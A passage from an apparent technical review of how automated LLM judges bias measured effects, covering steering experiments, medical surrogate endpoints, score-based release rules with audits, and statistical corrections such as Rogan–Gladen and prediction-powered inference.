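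Smaller gaps are harder to detect. Suppose the judge's error rate is close to 5% in both arms and people label 125 outputs from each. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two rates is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 125) = 0.054

The labels therefore cannot rule out a gap of about 5 points, which could account for a third of a 15-point effect. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 900 labels per arm.

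Sensitivity is even harder to measure, because it can be estimated only from outputs that have the trait. A random sample of 125 unsteered outputs would contain about six. Researchers can get more by labelling extra outputs that the judge flagged and weighting the results, as Danilov and colleagues did. They still need labels on outputs the judge didn't flag, and the *Coin Flip* audit had none.

### What adequate validation needs

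Validation needs labels from both arms because the bias depends on how the judge's errors differ between them. In the example, suppose researchers knew exactly how accurate the judge was on steered outputs, including its false-positive rate of 15%. If that rate were also 15% on unsteered outputs, the judged effect would be 12 points, which is slightly too low, but if it were 1%, the judged effect would be 25.3 points, which is far too high. Researchers could not tell which case applied by labeling more steered outputs.

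Researchers also need labels at each strength for which they report an effect. Suppose that steering never changes the trait, which stays at 5%, but that false positives become more common as the strength increases:

| Steering strength | False-positive rate | True rate | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 5.7% |
| Low | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Medium | 10% | 5% | 14.3% |
| High | 15% | 5% | 19.0% |

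Scientists often treat a response that grows with the dose as extra evidence of a causal effect. In this example, only the judge's errors grow with the dose. This problem would directly affect measures like that of Gao and colleagues, who fit a line to the share of successful outputs at each steering strength and use its slope to measure how steerable a concept is.

Robertson and colleagues try up to 50 combinations of layer and strength for each trait and keep the one that the judge scores highest. A search like this favours settings where the judge scores outputs too high. People should therefore label fresh outputs from the chosen setting after the search ends. This also saves money, because researchers who make a claim about only one strength don't have to label outputs at the others.

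The raters should not know which experimental arm an output came from, the steering strength, the judge's verdict or the effect the researchers hope to find. They should also use a definition of the trait written independently of the judge's instructions. For evil, the definition might be whether the text endorses harm to others or expresses an intent to cause it. Researchers can then use the raters' labels to detect instructions that describe the wrong property or a judge that misapplies them, and to correct the estimated effect.

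### Cheaper checks and what they rule out

Collecting hundreds of labels per arm takes a lot of work, so researchers often rely on easier checks, such as repeating the scoring with other judges. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared four judges, and the three that had been trained to follow instructions gave similar S-shaped curves. Those three came from different developers, so the shape probably doesn't depend on the quirks of one model. The fourth, a small model without that training, was unreliable.

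A second judge can't expose an error that both judges make, just as a second toxicity classifier can't. Judges are more likely to share an error when they have the same instructions. For example, several models told to accept any linked word may all accept "cold". Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, as in the hint experiments.

A control with random directions tests whether steering in any direction with similar strength would have the same effect. Danilov and colleagues steered their model in 50 random directions at each of three layers. Their judge found a consistent effect for 72% of the directions at the earliest layer, 60% at the middle one and 40% at the latest. A judge's report that steering had an effect is therefore weak evidence that the direction has a particular meaning.

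The control gave better support to one of the specific findings. Some real features made a model that was playing a character or telling a story behave like an AI assistant again, but none of the random directions did. About three or four of the 86 random directions that passed the judge's test would have had this effect if it were as common among them as among the real features that passed. Most of that evidence comes from the earliest layer, where the effect was less rare. At the latest layer, only 2 of 196 real features had the effect, so finding none among 20 random directions is almost no evidence of a difference.

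Comparing against random vectors can't rule out judge errors specific to the vector under study. If the evil vector fills a text with "cold" and "sad", the judge may wrongly mark the text as evil. A random vector is unlikely to produce those words, so the judge would rarely mark its outputs as evil. The evil vector would score much higher, and its false positives would look like a specific effect on evil.

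A high trait score can come from broken text, so some evaluations score coherence separately. Gao and colleagues label corrupted outputs separately, so a stream of repeated words doesn't have to count as a success. In the benchmark AxBench, a judge gives separate scores for the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The benchmark combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the three is low.

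The combined score can rise even when the model gets worse at the user's task, so readers also need the separate scores. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) compares its steering method with ordinary prompting on AxBench. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, the combined score was 1.05 with prompting and 1.51 with steering, but the score for following instructions fell from 1.77 to 1.47.

A judge can misidentify the trait even when the output is coherent. If its instructions are loose, it could count a well-written poem about grief in a cold winter as evil.

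## Choosing product changes by a judge's score

A company that rewrites its chatbot's prompt or switches to another model can have a judge score both versions on stored test questions. If the new version scores higher, the company must decide whether to release it immediately or first run an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. A/B tests can take weeks, so companies may want to skip them.

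Even a perfect judge can't show whether a change helps users, because it scores only the replies. In Schultzberg's support-agent example, the live outcome is whether the problem stays resolved, with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days. A new prompt could make replies more correct but so long that customers stop reading and contact support again. The score would correctly rise while the live outcome got worse. To release changes based on scores alone, the company needs evidence that changes that raise the score also tend to help users.

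### Surrogates in medicine

In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) trace the use of surrogate outcomes to clinical trials in which the real outcome was too invasive, uncomfortable or expensive to measure.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and

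P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means that among patients with the same value of the surrogate, treated and untreated patients have the same chances of the outcome. The surrogate therefore has to account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

When it doesn't, a trial can run into the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*).

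The best-known warning comes from drugs for irregular heartbeats. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, hospitals began monitoring patients' heart rhythms in the late 1960s, and doctors thought certain early beats might precede a lethal rhythm. They treated these beats for two decades without evidence that the treatment saved lives.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested this in 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six early beats an hour. Of these, 755 received encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress such beats, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo (interval 1.6 to 4.5). The risk of death from an irregular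 rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high (1.7 to 7.9), a danger that counting the beats more accurately would not have revealed.

A smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, had a similar pattern. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients given lorcainide had died, and only 1 of the 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. Even as a claim about heart rhythm, this conclusion relies on a comparison that excludes the patients who died.

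Prentice's criterion can fail because a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as a drug does if it calms early beats but harms the heart in another way. It can also fail without any such route. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example in which a hidden trait U, say general health, raises both the surrogate S and the outcome Y:

S = T + U and Y = S + U

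Here T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and it affects Y only through S. A treated person with S = 3 has U = 2 and Y = 5, while an untreated person with S = 3 has U = 3 and Y = 6. The treated person does worse at the same value of the surrogate, so the criterion fails. In customer support, U could be how easy a ticket is, since easy tickets tend both to get good replies and to leave customers satisfied.

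### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines several early signals into a prediction of a late outcome. They applied it to a job-training programme in California, using people's employment and earnings soon after the course to estimate its long-term effect. The index is a form of the two-step method from the crop-burning example. A model trained on older data predicts the average late outcome for people with background X and early signals S:

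h(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

Researchers then compare its average predictions in the two arms of the new experiment. According to Margueritte and colleagues, this requires that people with the same background be comparable across arms, as they are in a randomised experiment. It also requires that Prentice's criterion hold for the early signals and background together, and that the relation between signals and outcome be the same in the old data and the new experiment. The method suits early signals that lead to the outcome, not those the outcome produces, such as satellite images of burned fields.

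Chen tested the surrogate index on simulated experiments with 10,000 users, a fifth of whom had a known final outcome. Chen trained the index on that fifth and applied it to everyone. When the assumptions held, its typical error was about a third of the error from using the known outcomes alone. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect 68% of the time when a fifth of the treatment's effect bypassed the early signal, and 2% of the time when two-fifths did.

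A statistical check can compare the index with an estimate that doesn't need Prentice's criterion. But when a fifth of the effect bypassed the signal, the check detected this violation in only about 14% of the simulated experiments. With 100,000 users, the check detects smaller violations, but the index's intervals are also narrower, so smaller violations are enough to make them miss the true effect.

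The problem also appears in real data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Promotional emails raised the share of customers who visited the shop's website from 10.6% to 16.7% and the share who bought something from 0.57% to 1.07%. About 6.2% of all visitors bought something, so visits alone would predict a rise in purchases of 6.2% of the 6.1-point rise in visits, or roughly 0.37 points. The actual rise was larger, at 0.50 points, because visitors who had received an email were also more likely to buy (6.4%, against 5.4% of other visitors). When Chen hid four-fifths of the purchase data at random and repeated the analysis 500 times, the check detected the problem in 11% of the repetitions.

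A biased estimate can still lead to good decisions if its sign is right. Chen simulated a company that runs 200 small experiments and releases every change with a significant positive estimate. When it used only the known outcomes, again from a fifth of users, the company lost 84% of the gain that perfect decisions would have brought, mostly by failing to release good changes. With the surrogate index, it lost 40%. When Chen made the early signal point the wrong way in a tenth of the experiments, the loss with the index rose to 55%, and harmful releases rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per 200 experiments. The index still did better than the known outcomes alone, though waiting for everyone's outcome would have been a stronger alternative.

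These early signals come from real users in both arms of a live experiment. When a judge scores replies to stored questions, there are no users to observe, so a company that bases releases on those scores needs a different kind of evidence.

### Four levels of validity

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people may have in mind when they call an automated evaluation valid:

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
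|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | The judge marks a reply as a person would | Agreement with human labels |
| Systems | The judge ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
| Users within one experiment | The change affects a user's outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured for the same users |
| Changes | Changes that raise the score more also help users more | Many past changes with both effects measured |

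Most validation studies examine single outputs or whole systems, but the release decision depends on how judge scores relate to user outcomes across product changes. Prentice's criterion concerns users within one experiment, and stored test questions usually can't be used to check it because they aren't linked to users.

Schultzberg proves that a score can satisfy Prentice's criterion in every experiment and still be useless for choosing changes. The proof uses a construction like this one, in which the score carries the whole effect of each change:

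| Change | Effect on score | Effect on users per point of score | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

A team that sees the score rise by one or two points is still as likely to harm users as to help them. Conversely, if every change has the same effect on the score as on users, the score is a perfect guide to decisions, even if it fails Prentice's criterion because it misses how a change affects individual users.

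### When to release, test or drop a change

To learn how a change's effect on the score relates to its effect on users, a company needs a record of both effects for past changes. Under a rule that Schultzberg builds from such a record, the team releases a change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most, say, 10%, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

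In the paper's invented example, the effects of past changes have a standard deviation of 2 points on the score and 0.3 points on the resolution rate. The squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, so effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in effects on the resolution rate. The average change adds 0.5 points to the score and 0.05 points to the resolution rate. The estimated effect of a new change on the score has a standard error of 1 point.

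If both kinds of effect follow a bell curve, each extra point of measured score predicts a gain of about 0.09 points in resolution, with a standard deviation of 0.22 around the prediction. To be 90% sure of a benefit, the team needs a predicted resolution gain of 0.28 points, which requires a measured score gain of 2.94 points. A score gain of 2.0 points, the true improvement in the earlier chatbot example, would leave about a 19% chance of no benefit to users, so the team would have to test that change live even with a perfect judge. Under this rule, the team releases 14% of changes, drops 6% and runs an A/B test on the other 80%.

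A real company has to estimate these quantities from its own record of past changes. In simulations with a target rate of 5% for bad releases, the rule exceeded the target for 20% of the simulated records when each contained 100 past changes, and for 6% when each contained 400.

### How noise hides a relationship and pooling invents one

Every effect in the record comes from a limited number of test questions or users, and this noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, the true effects have variances of 4 and 0.09 and a squared covariance of 0.216. Noise adds 1 to the first variance and 0.09 to the second:

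true squared correlation = 0.216 ÷ (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

observed squared correlation = 0.216 ÷ (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

A team that looked only at the observed correlation might abandon a useful score. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known noise from each variance before calculating the correlation.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a company has the judge score the same live sessions it uses to measure the user outcome, a lucky batch of sessions can raise both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected figure averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6 in simulations. The corrected figure can also be wrong if the record contains only changes that had already passed a check on their scores. In one example, it is a perfect 1 when the true figure is 0.6.

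The judge's errors don't change the squared correlation if they shrink every score effect by the same factor. But switching models may trigger the judge's self-preference where editing a prompt does not, and the resulting errors can distort the relationship that the correlation measures.

Combining different kinds of changes can make the score and the user outcome appear related even when they are unrelated within each kind. Suppose model switches raise both by 3 units on average, and prompt edits lower both by 3. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. In a combined record with equal numbers of each, both variances are 10 and the covariance is 9, so the squared correlation is (9 ÷ 10)² = 0.81. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between model switches and prompt edits, which the team could already tell apart, so the score doesn't help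 the team choose between two prompt edits.

In a less extreme simulation, one type of change had a squared correlation of 0.72 and another 0.02, and pooling them gave 0.27. A rule fitted to the pooled data was meant to limit bad releases to 5%, but the rate among the second type was 10.6%. A rule fitted to that type alone would have required a score gain of 13.5 points, which would have sent all of those changes to an A/B test. Schultzberg therefore recommends defining the types of change before looking at the correlation. Comparing a judge with human preferences across very different models is an extreme case of pooling, and provides little information about small edits to one product.

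### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article by randomly assigning them to visitors. After removing experiments with faulty randomisation or too few views, Schultzberg kept 183 headline changes, one per experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get from the article, without withholding the point to make them click. The live outcome was the share of viewers who clicked.

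The corrected squared correlation was 0.023, so effects on the rating explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. Noise can't explain such a low correlation, because it would have reduced the true figure by only about a third, and the correction allows for that. Under the rule, releasing a headline with at most a 10% risk of no benefit would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

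The test shows that a precise rating can still predict the live outcome poorly, and that the rule then falls back on live tests as intended. It is weak evidence about whether a judge could predict clicks, because this judge was not asked to predict them. Its instructions rewarded headlines for giving information, and withholding that information can attract clicks. A judge asked which headline people would click, or a stronger model, might have done much better. The 183 changes also came from ten types of edit with only 9 to 27 examples each, too few to rule out a useful relationship within one type.

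### Support agents at Nubank

More favourable evidence comes from Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared an older support system with ten newer versions of an agent that handles questions about card delivery. Judges marked failures such as not checking delivery data or giving an incomplete resolution. The researchers measured customer satisfaction with a net promoter score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service.

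Versions with fewer judged failures had more satisfied customers. Two of the best versions cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised the net promoter score by up to 37 points. Another version barely changed the failure rate and brought almost no gain in satisfaction. The share of cases the agent resolved without human help also rose by 29 points, so the gain in satisfaction didn't come simply from passing difficult customers to staff. On four of the criteria, the judges agreed with the majority of three human analysts in only 73% to 89% of cases.

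Judged scores and live outcomes are related across these changes, but the evidence comes from a handful of versions of one product. The older system could only look up articles and transfer customers, while later versions could track a card and order a replacement, so almost any sensible measure would probably have favoured the later versions. The comparison between agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is closer to an everyday release decision. The GPT-5 version had fewer failures on every criterion except conciseness and did better with customers, but this is only one comparison.

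Results from the bank's other agents suggest that the relationship differs between products. For debt management, judged failures fell by 3.5 points and the net promoter score rose by 40. For credit limits, failures on two criteria fell by 15 and 11 points, but the net promoter score rose by only 4.5. The criteria differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rule learned from one agent could be badly wrong for another.

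Gupta and colleagues argue that their method reduces the need for live experiments. In practice, they used the scores to discard unpromising versions and tested the rest on customers, starting with 1% of traffic. Their results support using a judge to choose what to test, but don't show how often releasing without a test would have gone wrong, or whether any discarded version would have pleased customers.

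### Audits after release

A company that releases changes on scores alone stops learning whether those releases help. In Schultzberg's example, A/B tests continue only for changes with measured score effects between about −3.0 and +2.9 points. If changes with larger score gains stopped helping users, perhaps because developers had learned to write for the judge, the results of the remaining tests could stay almost the same.

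In a simulation of this problem, every point of true score gain beyond 2 lowers the expected benefit to users, starting in the seventh round of releases. The company keeps releasing about 19 of 150 proposed changes per round, and 31% of those released fail to help users, although the rule was meant to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests reveals the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

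Schultzberg proposes auditing a random share of the changes that the rule would release without a test, by running an A/B test on them anyway. Random selection matters because auditing only the releases a team had doubts about would give it a distorted picture of the rest. With 40% of such releases audited, the company detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. Harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run.

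At that rate, seven or eight of the 19 releases in each round still need a live experiment. Each experiment can run alongside its release, with a small share of users kept on the old version, so it doesn't delay the change. A lower audit rate would require fewer experiments but take longer to reveal a problem, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate an open question.

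## Correcting a judged comparison with human labels

In the support-chatbot example, the judge passed 58.55% of the old version's replies and 58.30% of the new version's, although the true shares of good replies were 63% and 65%. The company can recover the true comparison by having people label a random sample of replies from each version. It can then compare those labels with the judge's marks to see how the judge errs on each version. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, while prediction-powered inference uses it to estimate the judge's average error.

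### Undoing the judge's error rates

Recall how an arm's judged pass rate depends on its share p of good replies and on the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp):

judged rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for p, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (judged rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the old version, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, this gives 0.5355 ÷ 0.85 = 63%. For the new version, with a sensitivity of 0.87, it gives 0.5330 ÷ 0.82 = 65%. The corrected effect is +2.0 points, compared with −0.25 points before correction.

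The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.85, an error of one point in the judged rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate, and with a J of 0.10 it becomes 10 points. The company also has to estimate J from the labelled sample. If the true value is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.05, the formula multiplies the numerator by 20 instead of 10.

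A weak judge can therefore make the corrected result less precise than the human labels would be on their own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the condition a judge must meet to avoid this. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even with unlimited judged replies. None of the judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

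### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the error rates. Count a good reply as 1 and a bad one as 0, do the same with the judge's passes and fails, and subtract the judge's mark from the human label. The result is +1 when the judge failed a good reply, −1 when it passed a bad one and 0 when it was right. The average of these differences in the labelled sample estimates how far the judged rate is from the true one:

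estimate = judged rate + average of (human label − judge's mark)

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies the judge failed, as a share of all replies | 6.30% | 8.45% |
| Bad replies the judge passed, as a share of all replies | 1.85% | 1.75% |
| Average difference, human minus judge (points) | +4.45 | +6.70 |
| Judged rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |
| Corrected rate | 63.00% | 65.00% |

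The company must calculate the average difference separately for each arm. If it pooled the labels and added the same 5.6 points to both judged rates, the difference between them would still be −0.25.

The method makes no assumption about the judge. The true rate always equals the judged rate plus the average difference, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The same arithmetic works for scores on a scale, where sensitivity and specificity have no direct equivalent. The labelled replies must be a random sample of that arm's replies.

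### How many labels a comparison takes

The precision of the corrected effect depends on how much the human-minus-judge difference varies from reply to reply. Because that difference is always +1, −1 or 0, its variance is the share of replies the judge got wrong minus the square of the average difference. This is 0.0815 − 0.0445² = 0.0795 for the old version and 0.1020 − 0.0670² = 0.0975 for the new one. If the company labels m replies per arm and has so many judged replies that their sampling error is negligible, then

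standard error of the effect = √((0.0795 + 0.0975) ÷ m)

For a standard error of one point, m must be about 1,770. If the company compared the human labels directly, without the judge, the two variances would be 0.63 × 0.37 and 0.65 × 0.35, and it would need about 4,600 labels per arm. Using the judge therefore reduces the labelling by more than 60%.

Even 1,770 labels per arm would be too few for a reliable decision. A true gain of 2 points would be only two standard errors, so the company would get a statistically significant result about half the time. Raising that to the usual target of 80% would take about 3,500 labels per arm. With 300 per arm, the standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% interval extends 4.8 points either way, so the company would detect the gain only about 13% of the time.

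Larger effects need far fewer labels to confirm. With a judge of similar accuracy, about 140 labels per arm would be enough to detect a 10-point effect 80% of the time. The standard error also depends on the number of judged replies. With 1,770 labels, it rises from 1.0 to 1.2 points when each arm has 10,000 judged replies instead of an unlimited number.

### Which correction is more precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a comparison of the two corrections from January 2026, proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. The proof assumes that chance alone decides which cases people label. The paper also examines a tuned version, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the judge's marks:

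estimate = average human label + λ × (judged rate among unlabelled replies − judged rate among labelled replies)

If the labelled sample contains unusually many replies that the judge passes, the second term lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Researchers choose the λ that minimizes the variance, and this λ is close to 0 when the judge is weak. For pass/fail marks, no other standard estimator using the same data is more precise in large samples.

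The paper's formulas give the number of labels needed in the chatbot example for a standard error of one point. The last column is for a different judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are only 60% in both arms.

| Method | Labels per arm, chatbot judge | Labels per arm, weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,400 | 120,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,800 | 7,700 |
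| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1,600 | 4,400 |

With the weak judge, ordinary prediction-powered inference does worse than using the human labels alone, because it gives full weight to the judge's marks, which are mostly noise. The tuned version gives them almost no weight.

Simulation results matched the theory in sets of 2,000 cases with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled by people. The tuned version's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of ordinary prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

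The paper then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods were given a tenth of them. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were both weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In some comparisons, none of the uncorrected 90% intervals from 1,000 random splits of the data contained the true win rate. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

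Intervals of 27 to 30 points are too wide to rank models of similar quality. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points, so the judges added nothing useful on this task. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also found human labels alone to be more precise on Chatbot Arena.

### Choosing which cases people label

Political scientists who label documents with language models use a close relative of prediction-powered inference. Egami and colleagues introduced it as design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The researcher decides the chance that each document goes to a human reader and uses that known chance to weight the correction. In its simplest form, a document that nobody reads keeps the model's label, and one that a person reads gets

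adjusted label = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ chance of being read

Suppose a document has a 10% chance of being read by a person, and the model gave it a 0 but the person labels it 1. Its adjusted label is 10. For every such document that a person reads, about nine others with the same error go unread and keep their 0, so the ten average 1, the correct label. The researcher then uses the adjusted labels in an ordinary regression. If every document has the same chance of being read and the regression compares two groups, the result is essentially prediction-powered inference in each group.

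Across 18 labelling tasks, the method designed by Egami and colleagues had little bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It needs the full set of documents from the outset, and it is designed to avoid bias, not to minimise the typical error. When Baumann and colleagues tested this kind of correction on social-science hypotheses, it reduced false positives but missed more real effects.

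Researchers can label more replies where the judge is less reliable, provided they know each reply's chance of being labelled. In the control arm of the chatbot example, about 15% of the replies the judge fails are good, while only 3% of those it passes are bad. Labelling failed replies at twice the rate of passed ones, and weighting the labels to correct for the difference, would reduce the number of labels the tuned method needs from about 1,600 per arm to 1,350.

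If the company oversampled the failed replies in this way but forgot the weights, prediction-powered inference would return 66.2% and 69.0%, a gain of 2.8 points, which is too large. The Rogan–Gladen correction would also be wrong, because a sample with too many failed replies makes the judge's sensitivity look too low.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled sample contains the wrong proportion of good replies. Suppose the company labels equal numbers of good and bad replies from each arm, perhaps to measure specificity more precisely. Sensitivity and specificity are unaffected, so Rogan–Gladen still gives 63% and 65%. Prediction-powered inference gives 61.05% and 62.30%, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If the labels come from another population, the question is the same as for the satellite images in the crop-burning study. Either good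 and bad replies may still get each mark at the same rates, or replies with a given mark may still be good at the same rate.

### Correcting one model with another model's labels

Labelling every arm is expensive, especially for a company that tests many versions against the same old one. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) notes that methods such as prediction-powered inference need human labels for each new model and benchmark, which limits their use at scale. A company could instead measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every model. This works if the judge's marks depend only on whether an answer is right, and not on which model wrote it or how it is written.

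In the chatbot example, applying the old version's error rates to the new version gives 0.5330 ÷ 0.85 = 62.7%, so the company would measure a loss of 0.3 points. The correction couldn't have given a positive effect. With the same specificity and the same J in both arms, the specificity cancels and

corrected effect = judged effect ÷ J

Because J is positive for any judge that is better than guessing, a shared correction never changes the sign of the judged effect. If the sign is wrong, the correction makes the error larger.

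Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case of this when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key provided the true labels. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample, and the methods estimated the difference in accuracy on the rest. The table shows the results for biology, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

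| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each model's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

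Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, so it did little better than guessing on Gemma 3's answers. Dividing the judged difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's J gives −33 points, which is biased because it applies Qwen's J to Gemma 3 as well. Using separate human labels for each model removes this bias, but Gemma 3's J is so close to zero that dividing by it makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate useless.

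The tuned method got the sign right but estimated the difference at almost three times its true value, possibly because of how the questions happened to be split. With such a weak judge, the estimate depends mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3's lead was probably larger than in the rest. Fiedler used the same split for both judges, so their similar results are not independent evidence of a fault in the method. Still, an error this large would be rare if the intervals were accurate.

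Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them as a check before trusting a shared correction. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J with Mistral Large was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02. A researcher might therefore have accepted that the judge was equally accurate on both models. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

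An uncorrected comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracies by about 39 points, scoring them at 72% and 70% when the true values were 33% and 31%. These errors cancelled, so the judged difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the errors didn't cancel and the judged difference was −4.0 points.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found similar effects when comparing seven methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Errors by the automated judges unfairly favoured some methods and harmed others, and the judges' overall agreement with people didn't fully explain which methods gained or lost.

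A company can sometimes safely use the same labels for both arms if it knows why the judge's accuracy differs between them. If the only reason is that the judge is more accurate on short replies than on long ones, the company can measure the error rates on the old version's replies, correct for errors on short and long replies separately, and combine the results in the new version's proportions of short and long replies. If length is only part of the reason, a correction based on the old version's labels will still be misleading. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends the separate corrections to many groups by adjusting a judge's confidence to match human preferences within each group, such as pairs with one much longer answer. The paper proves that naming a group explicitly gives a tighter limit on the remaining bias than relying on the adjustment to infer the group from the text.

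### Learning a correction and auditing it

In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan propose a compromise between sharing labels and collecting a full set for each arm. They use one model's labelled answers to learn a curve that converts the judge's score into the score expected from a better rater. The curve can also account for the length of the answer. They apply it to the other models and check it on a small labelled sample from each. If the average difference between the better rater's scores and the predictions is clearly not zero for some model, they either relearn the curve for that model or decline to report its score.

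They tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, answered by five configurations: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration deliberately made unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the scores that counted as true.

With the deliberately unhelpful configuration left out, the raw judge's 95% intervals never contained the true average score in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. The correction also reduced the typical error by 72%. Ranking improved less, since the raw judge already put 91% of pairs in the right order and the best version of the correction averaged 94%. With GPT-5 scores for 5% of the answers, Landesberg and Narayan report 99% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of having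 GPT-5 score everything. But there were only ten pairs, and four included the unhelpful configuration, which is easy to rank last.

The audit passed three configurations and failed the unhelpful one, whose predicted score was 31 points too high on a 100-point scale. The curve had been learned from ordinary answers and did not hold for deliberately confusing ones. In a separate test on programming tasks, where GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the predictions were 6.5 points too high.

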